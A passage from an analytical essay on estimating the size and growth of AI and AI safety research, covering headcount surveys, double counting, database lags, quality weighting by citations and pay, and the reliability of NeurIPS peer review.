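Counting by organisation also works badly for people who don't belong to one. The largest technical row is "Other", which covers independent researchers, students and trainees. It accounts for 80 of the 277 people, with a range of 15 to 150.

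A few months later, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined McAleese's count with two other estimates for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice:

| Basis of the estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
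| McAleese's count, with small changes | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | about 310 | about 107 |

Hilton's final figure was 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The estimate that includes a share of academic research has more than twice as many technical people as McAleese's list, which suggests that many of them work in ordinary university departments. Hilton's previous figure, from 2022, was 300. He attributes the increase of a third to a better estimate rather than a notable change in the field.

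### The 2025 count

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. He calls the staff numbers intuitive guesses, and this time he gives no ranges.

Taken at face value, the two counts imply that technical staff grew by 30% a year and non-technical staff by 80% a year. The second rate is hard to believe. McAleese's tables make it possible to see where the additional non-technical people came from:

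| Non-technical organisations | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 76 | 166 |
| In existence by 2022, but only on the 2025 list | n/a | 128 |
| Founded after 2022 | n/a | 195 |
| "Other" | 10 | n/a |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The table of organisations adds up to 489, slightly less than the 500 in the text. The twelve organisations on both lists grew by 30% a year. Another 195 people work at organisations that did not exist in 2022, such as the European AI Office, and most of these are probably real growth. But 128 people work at organisations that existed in 2022 but are missing from the earlier non-technical list.

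Some of those omissions come from a change in scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute study AI's effects on society generally, so they hardly fit the 2022 definition. McAleese said in 2025 that his technical list covers several risks, including misuse of AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Corrections from insiders

Readers who worked at the listed organisations corrected some of the numbers. McAleese had listed 25 FTEs for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there questioned the figure in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The centre works on a very broad range of topics in AI governance, ethics and the humanities. The staff member thought perhaps a quarter of that work was specifically relevant to governing the most powerful future systems, which would be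 about 6 FTEs.

McAleese had already tried to count only the relevant part of each organisation's staff, and replied that his estimates might be too high in some cases. His 2022 count gave the same centre 4 FTEs, so its growth over three years would be 84% a year with a later count of 25, but about 15% a year with a count of 6.

The staff member expected a similar problem at other broad institutes, but the whole list shouldn't be cut by three quarters, because some organisations were undercounted. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, another insider thought the listed 10 FTEs should be about 18, even after excluding colleagues who didn't work on safety. A third commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, not 30. These corrections only change the three organisations' combined total from 65 FTEs to about 64, because the large errors in the individual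 estimates nearly cancel.

It would therefore help to ask one insider at each organisation how many people work there and what share of their time goes to safety. The two lists contain fewer than 120 organisations, so this would take one person a few weeks. Insiders may overstate how relevant their own work is to safety, but they at least know what their colleagues do.

### Counting people twice

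Adding up organisations' headcounts counts a person twice if two employers both include her as full time. Commenters on the 2022 post found several cases. McAleese had at first counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, as a separate group. One commenter found that four or five of eight leading authors that year already appeared under other organisations. Another found that one of the five people on a Leverhulme Centre page was already in the count for a neighbouring Cambridge centre.

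McAleese got the 80 people under "Other" by going through about six months of Alignment Forum authors one by one and keeping only those who didn't work at any other listed organisation. This is the right method for the whole field, because an analyst can spot duplicates in a list of names but not in staff totals, and can then divide each person's time between employers.

The potential for error is greater in databases that record positions. AI Watch links the researcher Paul Christiano to ten organisations, so counting positions instead of people would count him ten times.

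The 2025 list had a simpler duplicate. Apart Research, a safety research organisation, had two rows, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40, until a reader pointed out the duplication. It now has one row, with 30 FTEs.

### Why the past keeps growing

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that McAleese's revisions to earlier years consistently went upward. For example, the 2022 post implied that there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but the new post implied more than 100. The commenter suggested that with each update, McAleese finds people he had missed, many of whom have been in the field for years. If the latest count has the same problem, the size of past revisions indicates how many people it is missing. The commenter estimated an undercount of 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

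McAleese replied that he had made the revisions because he had added more organisations and changed how he estimated earlier years. He has only one staff number for each organisation, so he has to assume how many people worked there in the past. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had been its current size since its founding. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the same number as on his new list.

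The second reason has nothing to do with missing people. Applying both assumptions to both lists shows how much each reason contributed to the revision for 2016:

| Technical FTEs in 2016 | Straight-line growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 2022 list | about 25 | 110 |
| Using the 2025 list | about 26 | 108 |

The entire revision comes from the new assumption. The added organisations barely change the 2016 figure, so that figure is not evidence that the current count is too low. The new assumption also seems worse than the old one. Another commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, but the new series has about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

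The commenter has a much better case for 2022, however. McAleese counted that year directly, so the growth assumption doesn't matter. In addition to the 128 non-technical people, roughly 120 technical people on the 2025 list work at organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. If these organisations were half their present size in 2022, the first count missed about 120 people, a third of the 363 it found. If they were already at their present size, the number missed was about two thirds of 363.

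So McAleese's reply explains the revision the commenter had pointed to, but not the underlying problem. A third to two thirds is somewhat lower than the commenter's 50% to 100%. It could still be too high, because some of the missing people may be in the 2022 "Other" row and some of the organisations didn't fit the old definition. It could also be too low, because the 2025 list surely misses organisations that existed in 2022. The insider from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that academics who work on safety outside safety organisations were missing, and so were many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations. He had already said, in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum answer about the size of the field, that he suspected the number of people in academia was growing faster than the number at new organisations.

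The field had about 1,500 to 1,800 FTEs in 2025, not 1,100, if that year's count missed the same proportion as the 2022 count. The lower end seems more likely because the second search was more thorough.

No full recount for 2026 appears to be public. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says it commissioned newer estimates that remain unpublished. Based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field, he is fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is in the thousands, not tens of thousands. This is higher than McAleese's total, even though misalignment is only part of AI safety, but Todd doesn't explain whom he counts.

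### What late discoveries do to growth rates

New people and organisations take time to appear in any list. One reader of the 2025 post asked whether growth was levelling off, because the curves flattened in the final year. McAleese answered that it was only September and that his data did not yet include all the organisations that would start in 2025.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in AI Watch. It lists 931 positions that started in 2021, 717 in 2022, 534 in 2023 and 32 in 2024. The 43% drop between 2021 and 2023, and the near absence of positions in 2024, are far more likely to mean that nobody had entered the recent positions yet than that hiring fell, because McAleese's lists show dozens of new organisations in the same period. Departures are missing too. Of the 9,061 positions in the database, 68% have no end date, and many of those people must have moved on.

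Suppose a list includes a share c₀ of the people who were active in an earlier year and a share c₁ of those active n years later. If the field really grows at a rate g, the list shows growth of

(1 + g) × (c₁/c₀)^(1/n) − 1

For example, a list made in 2025 might include 90% of the people active in 2022 but only 60% of those active in 2025. If the field grew by 25% a year, the list would show growth of only 9% a year.

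Comparing two counts, each made in the year it describes, avoids this error because both miss the newest people. McAleese's technical counts of 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply growth of 30% a year, close to the 28% that his 2022 model estimated for the years since 2000. But his second search was wider and probably missed a smaller share of people, so 30% is likely too high. Adding the 60 to 120 technical people who seem to be missing from the 2022 count lowers the rate to between 15% and 22%, which is probably too low because nobody has yet added the people missing from the 2025 count.

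The same bias affects counts of the whole AI field that rely on publication databases or LinkedIn profiles. An analyst who keeps old copies of a database can correct for this bias. If the first copy to cover 2022 listed 8,000 authors for that year and a copy from 2026 lists 10,000, the first copy was at most 80% complete. Dividing the latest year's count by 0.8 gives a better estimate, provided the database adds new records no faster than before and hasn't changed its definition of AI.

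## Quality weights from citations, venues and pay

Even a complete list of AI researchers would not show how much research they do, because average quality could rise or fall as the list gets longer. An analyst could weight researchers by quality without asking experts to read their work, using how much they publish, where they publish, how often others cite them or what employers pay them. Researchers differ enormously on each of these measures, but it is much harder to tell from them whether average quality falls as a field grows.

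### Prolific authors

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors who have written n papers is proportional to 1/n². If 10,000 people in a field have written exactly one paper, then 2,500 have written two, 1,111 have written three and 100 have written ten. If nobody has written more than 100, the field has about 16,350 authors, and 61% of them have only one paper. The 7.5% with at least eight papers wrote half of the papers, counting each paper once for every author, and the top 1% wrote about 18%.

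Price proposed a more extreme rule, that half of a field's papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the number of authors (*Price's law*, Kris Yotam's wiki). In the example, this would be 128 people, or 0.8% of the field. Under Lotka's law, half the output comes from more than 1,200 people, so the two rules can't both be even roughly right for a field of this size.

Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of the evidence on scientific elites, reports that the physicist William Shockley found a log-normal distribution of publications and patents at two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In such a distribution, most scientists publish very little. It arises when many independent factors multiply. Someone who is 30% better than a colleague at each of five steps, from choosing a problem to writing up the results, will produce 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as much. Both laboratories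 selected their staff carefully, so his finding shows that output can be very unequal even among strong researchers.

Even when output is unequal, growth lowers a field's average quality only if the newcomers are worse than the people already there. If a field becomes 100 times larger and its distribution of output stays the same, it will have 100 times as many people with at least ten papers, and the average will not change.

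### Price on eminent scientists

Price made a separate claim about the number of good scientists, which does imply a falling average quality. The summary that Muehlhauser and Sinick quote gives doubling times of 10 years for lower-quality science, 15 years for all scientists and 20 years for higher-quality science. In *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Pendlebury quotes Price as writing in his 1963 book that the size of science, measured by the number of journals, tends to double in 10 to 15 years.

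The choice of doubling time matters. If a field of N people doubles every T years and its number of eminent members doubles every 20, then

eminent members ∝ N^(T/20)

With T = 15 the exponent is 0.75. With T = 10 it is 0.5, which gives the square-root version of Price's claim.

Suppose a field of 1,000 people, 100 of them eminent, grows to 100,000. Under the square-root version, a field 100 times larger has only 10 times as many eminent members, or 1,000, so their share falls from 10% to 1%. With an exponent of 0.75, about 3,200 are eminent, or 3.2% of the field.

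Neither version can be a general law, because the number of eminent people it gives depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. Under the square-root version, if a field is split into four equal parts, each part has half as many eminent people as the original field, so the total doubles even though nobody's work has changed.

The slower growth may also arise because some measures of eminence, like the Turing Award, honour about the same number of people each year however large the field is. Price's doubling times suggest that quality could fall as a field grows, but I would not use them to set the weights for AI.

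### Authors at one selective conference

The number of authors at a selective conference can grow with the field. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses NeurIPS authors to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers (21.6% of submissions) in 2019 and 2,671 (25.6%) in 2022.

These figures imply that submissions rose by 58%, from about 6,600 to 10,400, while acceptances rose by 87%. If the acceptance rate had stayed at 21.6%, NeurIPS would have accepted about 2,250 papers in 2022.

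Even with a constant acceptance rate, the count would not be a good measure of quality, because it would grow as fast as submissions do, whatever their quality. Suppose a conference receives 4,000 papers and accepts the best quarter. Later it receives 8,000, but all the additional papers are weaker than the 1,000 it accepted before. It still accepts a quarter, so the number of accepted papers doubles to 2,000, although only 1,000 meet the old standard. An analyst who counted accepted authors would conclude that the elite had doubled.

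The most recent count comes from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of top AI talent that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which reports their figures, NeurIPS had 9,617 different authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. This is growth of 39% a year.

The central estimates in the earlier sections show the field growing by 12% a year, from about 71,000 full-time-equivalent researchers in 2022 to 100,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of NeurIPS authors rose from about 14% of the size of the field to 26%. Authors and full-time equivalents aren't the same thing, but the number of NeurIPS authors grew so much faster than the field that they can't be a fixed top fraction of it.

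Ma and Yang could track only 33% of authors for 2022 (3,153 people) and 40% for 2025 (10,280), partly because the study depends on authors keeping structured profiles of their education and employment. Because the tracked share rose, the tracked group grew by 48% a year, even faster than the total number of authors. Using the tracked group to measure growth would therefore overstate the increase in researchers.

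The figures are more useful for comparing countries within a year, because every paper faces the same acceptance standard. Of the tracked 2025 authors, about 4,100 went on to work in China and 3,500 in the United States. The comparison could still be wrong if authors in one country are more likely to keep their profiles up to date.

Even within a single year, "top 20%" is a loose description, because the acceptance rate applies to papers rather than people. Someone who submits four papers, each with an independent 25% chance of acceptance, has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. The count is therefore biased towards people who put their names on many submissions.

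### Citations

Citations allow finer distinctions than a list of accepted authors, but average citations can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose every AI paper cites R earlier AI papers, all of them a years old, and the number of papers grows at a yearly rate of g. The average paper then receives

R × (1 + g)^a

citations. With 20 references per paper, a three-year delay and growth of 8.8% a year, this is about 26. Without growth it would be 20. If authors start citing 40 papers instead of 20, the average doubles. None of this depends on how good the papers are.

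The usual remedy is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its year. This sets the average weight to 1 in every year, as does comparing researchers only with their contemporaries, so it can help identify the better researchers of 2025 but can't show whether researchers in 2025 were better than those in 1995.

Citations also have problems as weights when comparing researchers in the same year. Beckert and Kroll (2024), in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"*, point out that China has led for years in both AI papers and citations, while the general impression is that the main innovations come from the United States. They attribute the mismatch partly to the variety of technologies, methods and applications that count as AI. The general impression could be wrong, but an analyst who weighted researchers by citations would be assuming that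 it is without having looked at any of the research.

Citation counts also depend on how fashionable a topic is. A specialist in symbolic reasoning has fewer colleagues to cite her than an equally good specialist in language models. Beckert and Kroll interviewed experts and concluded that the older branches of AI still contribute to progress and should be considered when comparing countries.

Editors and authors can manipulate citations as well. Muehlhauser and Sinick quote an example from finance, where one journal had an impact factor (average citations per recent article) of 2.731, but only 0.748 without the journal's citations to itself. Some self-citation is normal, since specialists often publish in the same journal, but here it made up 73% of the impact factor.

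### Research spending divided by wages

Economists have a different way to adjust for quality. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb wanted to know whether research was becoming less productive in the American economy. To estimate the "effective number of researchers", they divided spending on research by the wage of skilled workers:

effective researchers = research spending / skilled wage

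When pay is the quality weight, a laboratory that pays ten people the skilled wage counts as having ten effective researchers, and so does one that pays five people twice that wage. This method works well if employers know which researchers are good and pay them accordingly.

However, it may not detect a fall in average quality over time. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, explain why. Suppose 100 researchers each supply one unit of ability and earn $100,000. The sector then hires another 100 people, who supply half a unit each and earn $50,000. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, and total ability rises from 100 units to 150. But average pay falls to $75,000, and $15 million divided by $75,000 is 200, the number of people. In symbols, if w is the price of a unit of ability, Z is total ability and L is headcount, then

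spending / average pay = (w × Z) / (w × Z / L) = L

Dividing by average pay removes the change in quality the analyst wanted to measure. The right divisor is w ($100,000 in the example), but calculating w from average pay requires already knowing average ability.

Bloom and his co-authors divided research spending by the average pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree, rather than by researchers' own average pay. Their measure should therefore pick up a fall in researchers' ability relative to other graduates, but not a fall that affects all graduates equally, as might happen when many more people go to college. The same objection applies to Douglas and Verstyuk's argument from steady pay in computing.

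Ekerdt and Wu compared the series from Bloom and his co-authors with their own plain count of American researchers and found similar growth since 1960. One would expect this if the wage adjustment removes little of the decline in quality, but also if quality did not decline.

Another problem with applying this method to AI companies is that the result depends on whether spending on computing is included. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on chips, and the skilled wage is $500,000, dividing payroll by the wage gives 2,000 effective researchers, while dividing total spending by the wage gives 10,000. The larger number might be acceptable as a measure of all research inputs, but not as a quality-adjusted count of people.

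Pay in AI has also become a poor guide to ability. The 110 staff of OpenAI's British subsidiary cost about £2.3 million each, so if an ordinary skilled worker costs £100,000, weighting by pay counts them as about 2,500 effective researchers. Some of them may be exceptional, but competition for scarce staff surely explains much of their pay.

### How far expansion lowers ability

Ekerdt and Wu estimated the fall in average ability differently, starting from the idea that people choose the work that suits them best. If the people most suited to research are already researchers, expansion has to draw in others less suited to it.

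They defined researchers as college graduates in science, engineering and related occupations who gave research or development as their main work activity in a US survey. To go back to 1960, they applied each occupation's share of researchers to census data. By this measure, the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The number of college graduates grew even faster, so researchers became a smaller share of graduates.

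In their model, each person has a general ability useful in any graduate job, and separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People first decide whether to go to college, and then graduates go into research if it offers them more than other jobs. Economists call this a Roy model. Researchers' average ability falls as research expands if the marginal researcher, who only just chose research, is less able than the average one.

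Nobody can observe the marginal researcher directly, so Ekerdt and Wu assumed that people who switch between research and other work are close to the margin, and compared their earnings with those of people who stay in research. After adjusting for gender, race and ethnicity, researchers who later left earned 5.2% less on average than those who stayed. This suggests that the marginal researcher is somewhat less able than the average one. Researchers' earnings have also become more spread out since 1960, as the model predicts if college expansion brought in less able people alongside the most able.

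They fitted the model to these data and estimated that average researcher ability fell by 49% from 1960 to 2017. Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth of college education. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised average ability, because a smaller share of graduates became researchers and they were the more suitable ones. An updated version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), puts the fall at 52.6% from 1960 to 2021. Both estimates equal about 1.2% a year, close to the 1.1% implied by Price's doubling times, though that is probably a coincidence.

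The fall in average ability also affects estimates of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. If average ability had stayed constant, American data would imply a φ of about −0.8 in Jones's growth model, meaning that earlier discoveries make later ones considerably harder. Allowing for the decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which corresponds to a φ of roughly zero. Part of the apparent shortage of good ideas would then be due to the fall in researchers' average ability.

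#### Other evidence for a decline

Ekerdt and Wu use evidence from test scores as well as pay. They cite work by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato on Denmark, where PhD enrolment expanded after a policy change in 2002 and the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially. For the United States, Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on a standard aptitude test in two surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores did not change in this way.

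They also counted citations to the patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career, adjusting for the year of the patent. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Comparing generations this way is more informative than comparing average citations per year, because it separates newcomers from the general trend.

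Later inventors may be just as able, though, and achieve less in their first ten years because they have more accumulated knowledge to learn before they can contribute. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they can't fully separate ability from experience.

The estimate from pay is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on how much the spread of earnings has grown among researchers and among other graduates. If employers now pay more for the same difference in ability, earnings will spread out even if ability hasn't changed, and the model will count some of the added spread as a decline in ability. The model also assumes that the distribution of ability in the whole population hasn't changed, so it leaves out any gains from better schooling or health.

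The estimated fall since 1970 also depends on assumptions about immigrants. It shrank from 37.6% to 31.7% when Ekerdt and Wu attributed all differences between immigrant and American-born researchers to ability. They consider this version extreme because it implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than 95% of American-born workers.

#### What this could mean for AI

AI could be quite different from American research as a whole. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, researchers' average ability falls because research takes a larger share of the workforce, not because the number of researchers rises. AI can grow by recruiting physicists and mathematicians who would have done research anyway. If it attracts the best of them, its own average quality may rise while the average in physics and mathematics falls. The same comparison of leavers and stayers would help here. If people who leave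 AI research earn less than those who stay, the marginal AI researcher is probably below average too.

Rapid growth also affects average research quality by increasing the share of young researchers. *Publish or Perish*, a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that the quality of individual scientists' research declines over their careers, but that more able scientists keep publishing for longer. Young researchers are therefore less able on average but at their most creative, so increasing their share has opposing effects on average quality. As growth slows, some of the less able newcomers will leave and average ability should recover somewhat.

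Still, it is useful to see how much the different estimates would matter if they did apply to AI. In Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 figures, headcount rose about sixfold and average ability fell by 49%, so total ability roughly tripled. One can describe this either as a fall of 1.2% a year or as a fall of about 23% each time the number of researchers doubles. For a field whose headcount grows by 12% a year, the results are:

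| Assumption | Change in average quality per year | Growth in effort per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quality stays the same | 0% | 12.0% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, same fall per year | −1.2% | 10.7% |
| Price, exponent of 0.75 | −2.8% | 8.9% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, same fall per doubling | −4.2% | 7.3% |
| Price, square root | −5.5% | 5.8% |

A fall of around 1% a year seems the most reasonable of these for AI, but it is still a weak guess, because the higher pay could have attracted better people. The two rows based on Price rest on the very strong assumption that only eminent researchers contribute anything.

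### Do ordinary researchers matter?

The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that science advances largely through the work of ordinary scientists. Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in the early 1970s by looking at whose work physicists cited. If great discoveries rest on many small contributions, those contributions should appear in the references. The Coles found instead that later discoveries built on the work of a relatively small number of physicists. Even papers of minor significance disproportionately cited eminent scientists.

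More recent figures support this. A study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, cited by Nintil, found that of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, only 1% published every year. This 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of papers with more than 1,000 citations, so their papers were about ten times as likely as other papers to pass 1,000 citations.

How much the elite contributes makes a large difference to a quality-adjusted count. Suppose a field's headcount doubles. The table shows how much its effective effort grows if the top 1% account for different shares of the initial total and everyone keeps the same quality weight as before:

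| Share of effort from the top 1% | Growth if the elite doesn't grow | Growth if the elite grows with the square root of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, from Lotka's law | 83% | 90% |
| 40%, from all papers | 61% | 77% |
| 87%, from papers with over 1,000 citations | 13% | 49% |

Doubling the number of researchers adds 13% to effective effort if only the most cited papers matter and all the newcomers are ordinary, and at least 61% if papers of every kind matter equally.

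However, citations probably exaggerate the elite's contribution. Scientists don't always cite the people who made the data, software and instruments they use, and they rarely cite failed experiments that saved them time. When several people have done similar work, authors may cite only the most famous. Large teams add to the exaggeration, because a laboratory head who signs all her students' papers will publish every year, while a student who does most of the work on one paper and then leaves will be among the other 99%.

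Luck also produces inequality. If a field has 100,000 equally able people, each with a one in 1,000 chance of making a major discovery, about 100 of them will make all the major discoveries, and a study of citations will find an extremely small elite. But halving the field would halve the number of discoveries, because nobody could have known in advance who the 100 would be. Every researcher in such a field should therefore have the same quality weight.

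Luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference in citations between researchers. People who publish every year for 16 years differ from their colleagues in some lasting way, and their papers are much more often among the most cited. But that difference could come from resources as well as ability. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) notes that some researchers are denied resources for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with their productivity. In AI, a researcher with access to 10,000 chips can run experiments that an equally able one at a small university can't. The first researcher's citations and pay would partly measure the value of the chips, so an analyst who also counted computing power separately would count it twice.

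The most useful quantity for studying growth would be how much research one more person would add, given the resources that person would have. A researcher can have a long list of famous papers and still add little if others would soon have made the same discoveries. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* states that the distribution of these marginal returns across researchers has "remained elusive". Because publications, citations and pay measure what researchers produced or earned, they don't show what the field would have lost without those researchers.

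## How well experts judge research quality

AI Impacts suggested that expert opinion could help adjust a count for quality. An expert who reads a paper can notice a careful negative result or a useful piece of software that citation counts would not reflect. But two experts may give the same paper very different scores, and experts who agree may still be wrong.

Rater reliability is the degree to which independent experts give the same work the same score. A common measure is r, the correlation between the scores of two raters who judge the same set of works. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if one rater's scores don't help to predict the other's. Averaging several raters raises reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel. If two panels have k raters each, the correlation between the panels' average scores is

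R = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on how reliably experts judge AI research comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice sent the same papers to two committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first trial, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. Both groups reviewed these papers through the normal process, with at least three reviewers per paper, a reply from the authors and a discussion.

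Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on the second trial, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to a random tenth of the papers and split these reviewers into two committees that did not know about each other.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
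| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. In both trials, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because the 2014 trial was small, Cortes and Lawrence think the true share that year could have been anywhere from 38% to 62%.

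Some of the disagreements were minor. Area chairs, who lead the committees, could mark a decision as borderline. If these decisions count as agreement with the neighbouring decision, the share of split decisions in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

The committees were also poor at picking out the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The committees rejected 26 of each other's 48 spotlights (54%), about the same share as of each other's ordinary posters (51%). They accepted all six of each other's choices for full talks, but only as posters. This is worrying for quality weights if a few outstanding works make up much of a field's total contribution.

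Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

The first and third parts varied about equally, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27. The paper concludes that half of the variation is subjective after correcting for leniency, which means r = 0.50, and considers this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. But the 0.55 correlation is between averages of at least three reviewers, and with r = 0.50 the formula gives R = 0.75 for panels of three.

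Working backwards from 0.55 gives an r of only about 0.29. The 2021 trial gives about 0.26, assuming four reviewers per paper, the usual number that *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) infers from public data. Both figures are probably below 0.5 because reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and adjust their scores, which makes the scores more alike than those of independent readers. An r of slightly under 0.3 therefore seems a better guess than 0.5 for raters who never talk to each other.

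In 2021, discussion barely changed how much the committees agreed with each other. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the discussions and 0.586 afterwards.

AI is probably not unusual in this respect. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older test in which journals received papers they had already published. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Reviewers rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review, mostly for serious methodological flaws. In clinical neuroscience, Rothwell and Martyn found in 2000 that reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

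Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee trial since 2021, although NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 that year to 21,575 in 2025 (The Decoder, *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal to redesign conference review, still relies on the 2014 and 2021 results. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, but that experiment concerned rules on reviewers' use of language models.

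Huang instead estimates what two committees would have done at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. His model uses 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to separate the quality of each paper from the noise in its reviews, and then simulates pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time, even though submissions grew 24-fold. The true rate may be somewhat higher. When Huang set the model to four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn.

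If reliability has stayed the same, that helps a long series, because any distortion from noisy scores should be similar every year.

### Review scores and later citations

Agreement doesn't show that scores are correct. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but learn nothing about quality.

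The researchers also compared the 2014 review scores with citations seven years later, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, most of which had appeared elsewhere, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The researchers concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

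Part of this contrast arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. If scores and log citations followed a normal distribution and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors below that. So reviewers probably did find it harder to tell good papers apart, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison of 0.05 with 0.22 suggests.

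Asking reviewers directly whether a paper could have a major impact helped a little. For accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. But the two committees agreed less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about quality (0.55). Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

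Citations are a flawed standard, as the previous section explained, so a low correlation does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. It does mean that weighting papers by reviewers' scores will produce very different rankings from weighting them by citations.

### Single articles and whole institutions

Governments have compared expert scores with citations on a much larger scale. Italy's national research assessment for 2004–2010 scored many articles with an algorithm based on citations and the journal's standing, and others by expert review. To test whether the two methods were interchangeable, ANVUR, the agency in charge, applied both to more than 9,000 journal articles, about 10% of those submitted. It reported "more than adequate concordance" between the methods.

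Critics looked at the same results and disagreed. *Do they agree?* (2015) finds good agreement in only one research area, economics and statistics. According to *Errors and secret data in the Italian research assessment exercise* (2017), the final sample was also not random. ANVUR drew a random sample but then excluded every article that the algorithm could not classify clearly, such as articles with few citations in prestigious journals.

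Leaving out the difficult articles can make agreement look higher than it is. Suppose the algorithm clearly classifies 700 of 1,000 articles, and experts agree with it on 60% of those. If they would agree with its best guess on only 35% of the other 300, agreement across all 1,000 is 52.5%, but the published figure is 60%. Reviewers of a published article can usually also see where it appeared. If both the experts and the algorithm give higher ratings to articles in famous journals, they will agree even if the content of the article had little effect on either rating.

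Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) relies mainly on experts. In the 2021 round, 1,120 of them assessed 185,594 pieces of research over a year, giving each piece between one and four stars. That is an average of at least 166 pieces per expert, so few can have received a very careful reading.

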